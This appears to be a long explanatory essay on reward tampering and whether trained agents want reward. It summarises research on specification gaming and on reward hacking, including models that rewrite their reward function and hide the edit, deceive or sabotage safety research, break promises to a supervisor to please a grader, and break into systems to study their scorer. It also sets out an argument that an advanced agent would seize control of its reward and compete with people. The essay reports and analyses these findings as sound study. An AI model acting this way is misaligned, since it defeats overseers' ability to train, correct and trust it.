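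These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can read it, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Another is that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function will be in force later. For agents that anticipate changes to the reward function, it must also carry no information about what will happen next.

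Using the present reward function doesn't prevent input tampering. If the function scores camera images, a robot can leave the function unchanged and still predict a high score for holding a picture in front of the lens. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine would still use the delusion box. Bill Hibbard's solution was to define the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations, since a robot that has covered its own lens can know that nothing behind the picture has changed.

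This solution requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The reward function also has to interpret the model correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that one model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the other.

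Everitt and colleagues' designs apply to agents that maximise the objective their designers give them, but a policy network may have learned to pursue something else. Even with a perfect defence against tampering, the designer still has to write a good reward function.

### Can an agent learn from reward what the reward is for?

A planner can use its present reward function only if it has access to that function. Many agents receive only numerical rewards and have to infer what produces them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent can't learn from its observations that people care about the event the reward is meant to signal rather than the reward itself.

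The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version of the argument for general readers, describes a magic box that displays how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's reward is the number that a camera sees on the display. The agent can explain its past rewards with either the *box hypothesis*, that reward equals the number on the box, or the *camera hypothesis*, that reward equals the number the camera sees.

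As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them don't change, however many rewards the agent collects. The agent can test them by writing 1 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It then receives a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis and gives the agent a reason to leave the paper there. The test could never have refuted the camera hypothesis, because the agent's reward always comes through the camera.

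Even an agent that thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely may find the test worthwhile. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent loses one step's reward by running the test, and 1,000 steps remain afterwards. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can gain 0.4 per step by using the paper, or 400 in total. The test is therefore worth running if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 0.6/400, or 0.15%. An agent that cared about only one further step could gain at most 0.4, so it would never run the test.

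Cohen and colleagues go on to argue that an advanced agent would threaten human survival. It could always make the camera slightly safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who might interfere, and more energy would always help. It would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth. The full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about how the world works, including where reward comes from.
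2. It decides rationally what is worth learning.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is possible and costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would tamper with its reward, while the last two are needed to conclude that people can't stop it. Someone could accept that an agent would cover its own camera and still doubt that it could defeat everyone who tried to uncover the camera.

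People who agree with Turner that trained agents probably don't aim at reward have challenged the argument's starting point, objecting that an agent might think of the camera hypothesis and decide not to test it, just as Turner's rubbish-collecting robot has a reason not to press its own reward button. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to investigate reward. For example, an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, can do well only if it finds out what raises the score in each.

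This answer shows that a capable agent may need to model its reward, but not that it ultimately wants reward. Cohen replies that the ultimate motive doesn't matter if the agent reliably pursues reward anyway. That is true, but an agent that pursues video game scores as a means to another goal might not cover the camera if doing so would undermine that goal. The argument is therefore most convincing for planners that learn their whole goal from reward.

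The third assumption can also fail. For an agent that has seen only chess positions, "reward comes from winning" would be a far simpler theory than one about a computer that simulates chess and stores the score in memory. Cohen accepts this for agents confined to a toy world, but expects most useful agents to need a model of the real world.

Designers can try to make one of the assumptions false. Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches and have concerns about all of them. *Myopia* makes the agent care only about the near future, so that the test loses more reward than it can gain. *Quantilization* makes the agent choose at random from the better actions a person might take. A risk-averse agent avoids experiments that might turn out badly. Other approaches are to imitate people instead of maximising reward, and to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

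### Treating reward as evidence

An agent could also treat its reward as evidence about an objective it doesn't know, instead of as the thing to maximise. More reward would then be valuable only if the agent could learn from it, and the agent could learn nothing about what people want from a signal it had produced itself.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to the reward function that a designer writes. Designers usually have particular training situations in mind, so the agent should interpret the function in that context. In symbols,

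P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) P(w)

where w is the true objective, w̃ is the reward function the designer wrote, and M is the training environment. The first term on the right is the chance that a designer with objective w, working in M, would have written w̃.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on grass and gravel, with a reward of −1 for each patch of gravel and 0 for everything else. The robot later comes to a marsh, where it can cross one patch of marsh or take a detour over three patches of gravel. As written, the reward function favors crossing, which scores 0, over the detour, which scores −3. But there was no marsh in training, so the designer would have written the same function whether marsh was harmless or would ruin the robot. If the robot considers 0 and −10 equally likely to be the true value of crossing, then crossing is worth −5 on average, so it takes the detour.

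*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, goes further and removes the reward signal. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Researchers now call such problems *assistance games*. The machine can't tamper with the objective, because it is a fact about the person and not a program in the machine.

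The machine might interfere with the evidence, but Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for the planners, its only reason to do so is to make the evidence more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. But seeking better information can also lead to harm, for example if a machine forces someone to answer questions about their preferences.

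The machine also needs the right theory of how evidence relates to the objective. The designer has to supply this theory, and the machine can't correct it from experience because it never observes the true reward. A common choice is to assume that people usually act in ways that serve their goals. This assumption doesn't hold for evidence that the machine has corrupted, and it may mislead even without corruption. Someone may eat vegetables because she likes them or only because they are healthy, and a machine that sees only her meals can't tell which. With a bad theory, the machine may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

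A third approach assumes that the reward the agent observes may differ from the true one, a problem modelled as a *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*. An agent that can learn the value of a situation only while in it is easy to fool, because if the situation corrupts the sensor, the agent's only evidence about it is corrupted too. With *decoupled feedback*, the user can comment on situations the agent isn't in, so the agent can detect the error from feedback it receives elsewhere.

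*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) examines agents that act while still learning what to value, and so may influence what they learn. In one of its examples, a program has to ask a user for a secret password but is rewarded when the user enters the right one, so it has a reason to tell the user the password. The paper defines a learning process as *uninfluenceable* if the agent can't manipulate it at all, and identifies a weaker condition, which it calls *unriggable*.

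One way to build an uninfluenceable learning process is to have the agent pursue the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that knows how the user gives corrections can predict that the user would then have chosen to reward diamonds. But the agent will ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest also designing the agent not to resist changes to the learning process itself, so that the user can replace the process with a fixed reward function if it causes trouble.

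Reasoning about unknown objectives also takes a great deal of computation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, because larger ones require decisions that are too hard to compute exactly. The paper proposes a method that scales better, but the most widely used language models still learn from reward signals.

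### Sycophancy to Subterfuge

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned to game its tasks would go on to tamper with its reward. Their paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, describes a series of training environments that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour:

1. In the earliest stage, the model earned reward by agreeing with the user's political views.
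2. It then earned reward by flattering the user in tasks that involved software tools.
3. Later, it could earn reward by altering a checklist to hide the fact that it hadn't finished its work.

The final environment was only a test. It gave the model access to a mock-up of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward. No earlier stage had trained the model to edit that function.

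The model rewrote the function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of these it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A comparison model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful but did not put through the series, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

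Denison and colleagues also tried two remedies. Retraining the model not to game the early environments reduced tampering but didn't eliminate it, and adding harmlessness training to the environments didn't prevent it.

Turner cites 8 cases in about 33,000 trials as evidence that trained models rarely tamper. The model rewrote its reward function in 45 trials. In 7 of those it also altered the tests, which is close to Turner's figure, so he may have counted only those. His general point still holds, because 45 cases are very few, a rate far below the 70% that his own test for a reward optimizer requires. But the comparison with the untrained model also shows that rewarding one form of misbehaviour can produce another that the training never rewarded.

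The experiment is weaker evidence of how often tampering would arise in ordinary training, because the researchers built every stage to reward misbehaviour. It also can't show why the model edited the reward function. The model may have wanted more reward, or it may have extended a habit of changing whatever file determined its score.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic similarly report that after a model learned to cheat on realistic programming tasks, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage AI safety research.

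## Where is the reward when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

The reward comes from a grader, which scores the model's answers during training and is normally absent when people use the model. Whatever the model pursues after training must therefore come from its weights (the adjustable numbers in its network) and the text it receives, including its instructions.

### From prompt to update

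A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is *pretraining*, and it needs no grader. It leaves the model with a great deal of knowledge and many habits of writing and reasoning. Reinforcement learning then repeats three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and samples several answers, one token at a time.
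2. A grader gives each answer a score.
3. An update changes the weights, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

In the terms used for the five-cell robot, the language model is the agent, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The grader is the reward function, and the score is the reward signal. The grader usually scores only the finished answer. Like the policy networks described earlier, the model doesn't normally receive the score as an input.

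### Three graders

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

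In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, an automatic checker compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs the model's program against tests. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking is often much easier than solving. Finding a formula for an integral may be hard, but a program can check a proposed formula by calculating its value at a few points. Many tasks have no such shortcut, so somebody has to supply the correct solutions or write the tests.

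A model can also grade its own answers. It might score an answer by how confident it was while writing it, or sample many answers to the same question and reward those that match the most common one. Neither method uses outside information about which answer is correct.

| Grader | Does the agent's learning change the grader? | An answer that scores too well |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | No, unless the developers retrain it | A polished answer with a hidden mistake |
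| Automatic checker | No | A program that prints the expected test results |
| The model itself | Yes, unless a fixed copy does the grading | A confident mistake |

The argument that it makes no difference where a reward is computed depends on the reward function staying fixed, so it doesn't apply to the last row. When a model grades its own confidence, the same weights produce the answer and the score, so each update changes both the policy and the reward function.

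### One group-relative update

Many recent reasoning models learn by *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. If answer i has score rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model gives four answers to a problem and the checker scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely.

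If all four answers get the same score, each score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the problem produces no update. (In practice, programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves.

Scores of 10, 5, 5 and 10 also give advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, because only the comparison within the group matters. A rare success has more effect. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each.

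Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the first answer includes a needless compliment to the user, the update makes the compliment more likely, along with the steps that solved the problem. Over many samples this effect tends to cancel out, provided that compliments are just as common in wrong answers. A habit that is more common in right answers will keep growing stronger, even if it does nothing to make them right.

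### The pull of the starting model

Many training runs subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The model then maximises

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π₀. He and colleagues use the known solution to this problem. The best policy gives answer y the probability

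π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the best policy is the starting model with each answer reweighted by its reward.

For example, suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests. At the start, it writes a proper solution 20% of the time, a program that merely prints the expected results 5% of the time, and a failing program 75% of the time. The checker gives 1, 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the first two are multiplied by e², or about 7.4:

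| Answer | Score | Starting model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper solution | 1 | 20% | 57% |
| Prints the expected results | 1 | 5% | 14% |
| Fails the tests | 0 | 75% | 29% |

The proper solution is four times as common as the trick both before and after training. If the trick had been four times as common in the starting model, it would still be four times as common after training, with the same grader and the same reward for both programs. The penalty is often much weaker than this. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) generally used β = 0.005 in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. At that value, the failing programs would practically vanish from the best policy, but the four-to-one ratio would remain.

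Real training does not reach this ideal policy. The same weights also produce every kind of answer, so changing one kind can affect the others and shift the ratio. But the score does not favor the proper solution, so any preference for it has to come from elsewhere.

Even without a penalty, training can reinforce only answers that the model produces. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, notes that a model too weak to produce an exploit can't learn it from reward. It also cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted exploiting the grader even after the researchers primed it to do so.

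### After the grader has gone

When someone asks a finished model a question, it receives no score and its weights don't change. So if the model works hard on a problem, it can't be responding to a reward for that answer.

Training may have left a language model with a tendency to solve problems, to follow instructions, or to do what it believes a grader would reward. The last tendency can operate even when no grader is present, because it requires only a belief about graders, which the model may have learned in training or may form from hints in the prompt.

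A language model's particular aim must come from the prompt, because the model has the same weights when one user wants an essay shortened and another wants it expanded. The weights determine how the model responds to such a request, including whether it takes shortcuts.

A grader is sometimes still present after training. Some systems sample several answers and use a reward model to pick one, and a company may monitor its model's answers or use them for further training. Even then, the model normally writes each answer before that answer is scored.

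### Training on the model's own confidence

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could improve with no external reward at all. Their method, Intuitor, keeps GRPO but replaces the checker's score with *self-certainty*:

self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and U gives every possible token the same probability. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If there were only two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0, 90% and 10% would score 0.51, and 99% and 1% would score 1.61.

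They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives its percentage scores on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming tests:

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

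Self-certainty did almost as well as correct answers in mathematics and better in programming, which neither version had practised.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls such rewards "intrinsic" because they come from the model's own predictions. They pass Barto and Şimşek's test, since the same formula works for any task. But they are nearly the opposite of a curiosity bonus for prediction error, because self-certainty rewards the model for being sure.

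The model could learn to be confident rather than correct. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the starting model as the grader, this happened after about 100 updates. The model began to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. They saw no such exploit when the grader changed along with the model, and concluded that changing the grader in this way protects against reward hacking (a common name for both specification gaming and reward tampering).

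Later work suggests that the protection is temporary. A study by He and colleagues compared five ways for a model to grade itself and varied settings such as the number of answers per question and the strength of the penalty. Nearly every run improved at first and then got worse. A model rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer initially matched one trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

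They explain both the rise and the fall as *sharpening*, in which training makes the model's existing preferences stronger. Let p be the probability of its most common answer. If each round of training reached the best policy for that round's reward, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Actual updates are smaller, but they go in the same direction whether the answer is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases.

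The methods failed in different ways. A model rewarded for the total probability of its answer wrote very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly.

In an experiment reported in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority answers improved and then quickly deteriorated. When the researchers removed the wrong majority answers, its performance stayed stable, so the damage seems to come from those answers rather than from self-grading as such. This isn't a practical fix, because identifying the wrong answers requires knowing the correct ones. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need the correct answers. It compares the patterns of certainty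 in different answers and uses the results selectively.

Intuitor's early gains have at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned to reason more carefully, as Zhao and colleagues believe, since its answers grew longer and it began to explain its programs before writing them. Or training may only have sharpened the model, making it better at using what it already knew. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but much of that gain must come from learning to give a proper answer, because it had started by producing repetitive nonsense in response to chat prompts. Sharpening doesn't rule out useful learning. In another of He and colleagues' experiments, training on problems the model got wrong still taught it to solve two problems it hadn't practised.

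### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained no useful information or were deliberately wrong. Before this training, the model could solve 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
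| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random scores can still change the model. If four coin tosses happen to give 1, 0, 0 and 1, the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, just as if a checker had produced the scores. But each answer is equally likely to score 1, so the effects should cancel over many updates. Something else must have pushed the model towards better answers.

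Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterward. At first, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have increased overall accuracy from 49% to about 58%. That is roughly 8 of the 21 points gained with random rewards, so the answers must also have improved in some other way.

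Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in the June 2025 version of their paper. In the February 2026 version, they attribute the effect to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can't go much above 0.06. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks increases, but it does block further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72. Random pushes up and down therefore no longer cancel, and habits that are already common become more common.

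*Checking the Checkers* describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a problem from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, which also fits this explanation.

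The other explanation is that random rewards can help any sufficiently strong model. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that clipping makes a model's answers more certain, but find that greater certainty isn't enough to improve them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Chen and colleagues also consider the clipping bias too small to act as a signal, and found gains in models outside the Qwen family. Those gains conflict with the results of Shao and colleagues, whose Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards made training collapse. The experiments used different prompts, models and clipping, so the question remains open.

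*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt also matters. The researchers replaced the problems with random tokens and gave random rewards. The results of training differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. They propose that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

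Some of the gain may not require training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for their baselines. They argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outperform the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that an irrelevant prompt sometimes raised the model's score considerably before training.

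In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability. Under any of these explanations, someone who read the reward function would learn very little about the trained model, which became more inclined to write Python even though its rewards were random.

### Cheating with and without permission

Other experiments examine what a model has learned to pursue. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that how far cheating on programming tasks led to other misbehaviour depended on how they framed the cheating. When they stated in the training prompt that the cheating was acceptable, the model could still learn to cheat, but this led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*.

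The exploit and its reward were the same in both cases, so the reward can't explain the difference. One interpretation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while cheating with permission doesn't.

A less reassuring explanation is that the model learns to misbehave in either case, but associates the behaviour with the wording of the training prompt. It would then seem well behaved until a similar prompt appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide misbehaviour behind such triggers. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing the model on prompts that resemble those from training.

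### Reasoning about the grader

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, so researchers can search it for references to the grader. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a stage of reinforcement learning before its safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scores or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt.

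Metagaming increased during this stage. For example, the model noted that it might be in an alignment test in 20.6% of its answers to such tests, up from 2%. It also referred to reward and searched for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the increase, because metagaming rose in one test about falsifying records while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

After safety training, metagaming in that test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention the grader. In a test where the model had a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In ordinary use, metagaming appeared in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

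These figures show that the model thought about graders, but not that it wanted their approval. Metagaming occurred alongside both good and bad behaviour, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that you can't read the reason for the bad behaviour directly from the chain of thought. They also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study and found no misbehaviour, but their model had rarely succeeded in exploiting its training tasks, so this doesn't contradict that study. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning about what "they" wanted it to think was so long that it "permits nearly any interpretation".

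### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change a model's belief about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, did this with copies of o3 from the same stage of training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

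In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then got a task that required a certain tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

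| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later model sided with the grader against the leadership in both conditions. The conflict between the two matters to the design because if the documents had mentioned only the grader, the model might have assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. The model's beliefs about the grader were in its weights, and it acted on them in a test where no grader rewarded it.

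Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly followed the supposed preference of the grader over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. To check the method, they trained three other models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also found that the ordinary version of a model called gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its tasks shifted by 86.

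This is the strongest evidence here that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model care what its grader rewards. But it has several limits:

- The definition doesn't separate a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means, for example to avoid being changed.
- The model may treat the grader as the best authority on what counts as good work, rather than as a source of reward.
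- Some difference between the two sets of documents, other than the preferences they describe, may have influenced the model.
- The copies of o3 had no safety training, and the tests covered only a narrow range of tasks.

The result also falls short of Turner's test for a reward optimizer, because the models did not try to influence the reward signal.

Evidence from inside the network could help with models that don't mention graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. In their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive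 Beliefs* (2026), they call these results evidence of grader awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research and reported in August that the agents seemed motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the scorer worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the most common reason in their chains of thought was to learn how to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

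An agent that wants reward for its own sake and an agent that only wants to pass its task would both have reason to study the scorer. The tasks may also have encouraged this behaviour. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader points out that the agents were instructed to hack, and that the investigators thought 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. The instructions also warned that other methods would fail, which gave the agents a reason to wonder how the scorer would check.

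The investigators could not rerun the main model to test whether the agents would have behaved differently with solvable tasks or without a scorer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

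## Which part of the system, if any, has the desire?

Which part has the desire depends on the theory of desire one accepts. In the five-cell robot, the learned values are the best candidate, because they determine where the robot goes, even after the reward has moved. But those values are assigned to cell numbers, so it is more accurate to say that the robot wants to enter cell 5 than that it wants the charger.

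Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and even about whether wanting water is the same kind of mental state as craving gin or aiming at world conquest (*Desire*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). Four things might make it true that the robot wants the charger: its reward function, its learned values, its pattern of behaviour, or its designer's wishes. The table shows what the robot would want under each answer.

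| What makes the statement true | Robot before training | Trained robot, just after the reward moves to the lamp | Fixed program that always drives right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The charger | The lamp | Nothing |
| Learned values | Nothing yet | The charger | Nothing |
| Pattern of behaviour | Nothing yet | The charger | The charger |
| Designer's wishes | Nothing, since only the designer wants anything | Nothing | Nothing |

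### The reward function

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder gave the best-known argument that the reward function has the desire, in his *reward theory of desire*. Julia Haas explains the theory in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind* (2022). It concerns intrinsic desires, or desires for things for their own sake, such as a wish for one's father to be happy. A woman has this desire if her brain can represent her father's happiness and uses that capacity to treat his happiness as a reward. A stronger desire produces a stronger reward signal, which has more influence on movement. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly compare the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O, since it identifies something familiar with something only science could find.

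A robot that computes its own reward from the cell number comes close to meeting this definition for cell 5. If a computer in the room computes the reward and transmits it, the robot's own representation of cell 5 plays no part in producing the reward, and it is unclear whether the robot meets the definition. Yet the two robots learn and behave identically. The problem doesn't arise for people, whose brains produce their own reward signals.

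Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* gives another reason to look for the desire in the reward function, which he says captures the agent's "aims". Suppose an agent's reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent may choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. Learning can't reverse this preference, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does.

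This view can explain mistakes. If the lamp gives a reward of 0.5 and the charger gives 1, a robot that has found only the lamp will keep going there, which is an error because the charger gives more reward. But if somebody moves the reward to the lamp, the view implies that the robot immediately wants the lamp, even though it still drives to the charger and cannot know about the change. Sripada's argument also assumes accurate values, which trained agents often lack.

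Some reward functions don't influence an agent's choices. A programmer can train a skill, such as switching on a light, with a "pseudo reward" for succeeding at it. The agent gets better at the skill but has no more reason to use it. Barto and Şimşek contrast pseudo reward with intrinsic reward, which changes the values the agent acts on. They say a motivated agent has to "want" to bring about an event and has to show this in its behaviour. By that standard, a reward function is not enough for a desire.

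A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to his argument for his theory of desire. Schroeder reasons that learning theory reveals what reward is, and that to be rewarded is to be given something one desires, so learning theory must also reveal what desire is. But in ordinary speech a reward is something a person deserves or works for, whereas in learning theory it is whatever reinforces behaviour. If these are different things, the argument fails and the theory needs other support, though it could still be true.

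### The learned values

Haas thinks Schroeder's theory covers too few desires. Someone who enjoys coffee also wants to grind the beans, though grinding is not rewarding in itself. On her *valuational theory*, an organism desires something if it unconsciously attributes either reward or expected value to that thing. For the robot, moving right from cell 3 is like grinding the beans, since it earns no reward but has a value of 0.9.

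Learned values alone would not distinguish ends from means. The robot's estimate for cell 4 is 1, but its estimate for the charger is 0, because the episode ends there and no more reward can follow. Judging by these estimates alone, the robot would seem to want cell 4 and not care about the charger. Haas avoids this result by including reward as well as expected value.

The values are most useful for explaining what happens just after the reward moves. Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) changes Schroeder's theory so that to desire something is, roughly, for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. On this view, the robot still wants to go to the charger because it still predicts a reward there, and it stops wanting to as that prediction falls.

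The forum post *wanting and liking* describes a harder case, in which rats retreated from a cue associated with salt. Researchers injected them with two compounds that imitate the brain's signals of dangerously low sodium, and the rats began to approach the cue. Their diet had always contained enough salt, so they could not have learned that it tastes better when the body needs it. A value stored from past experience would still have made them retreat. A reward function that depends on the state of the body explains the change, provided that the rats also remembered what the cue predicted.

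### Agents that store no values

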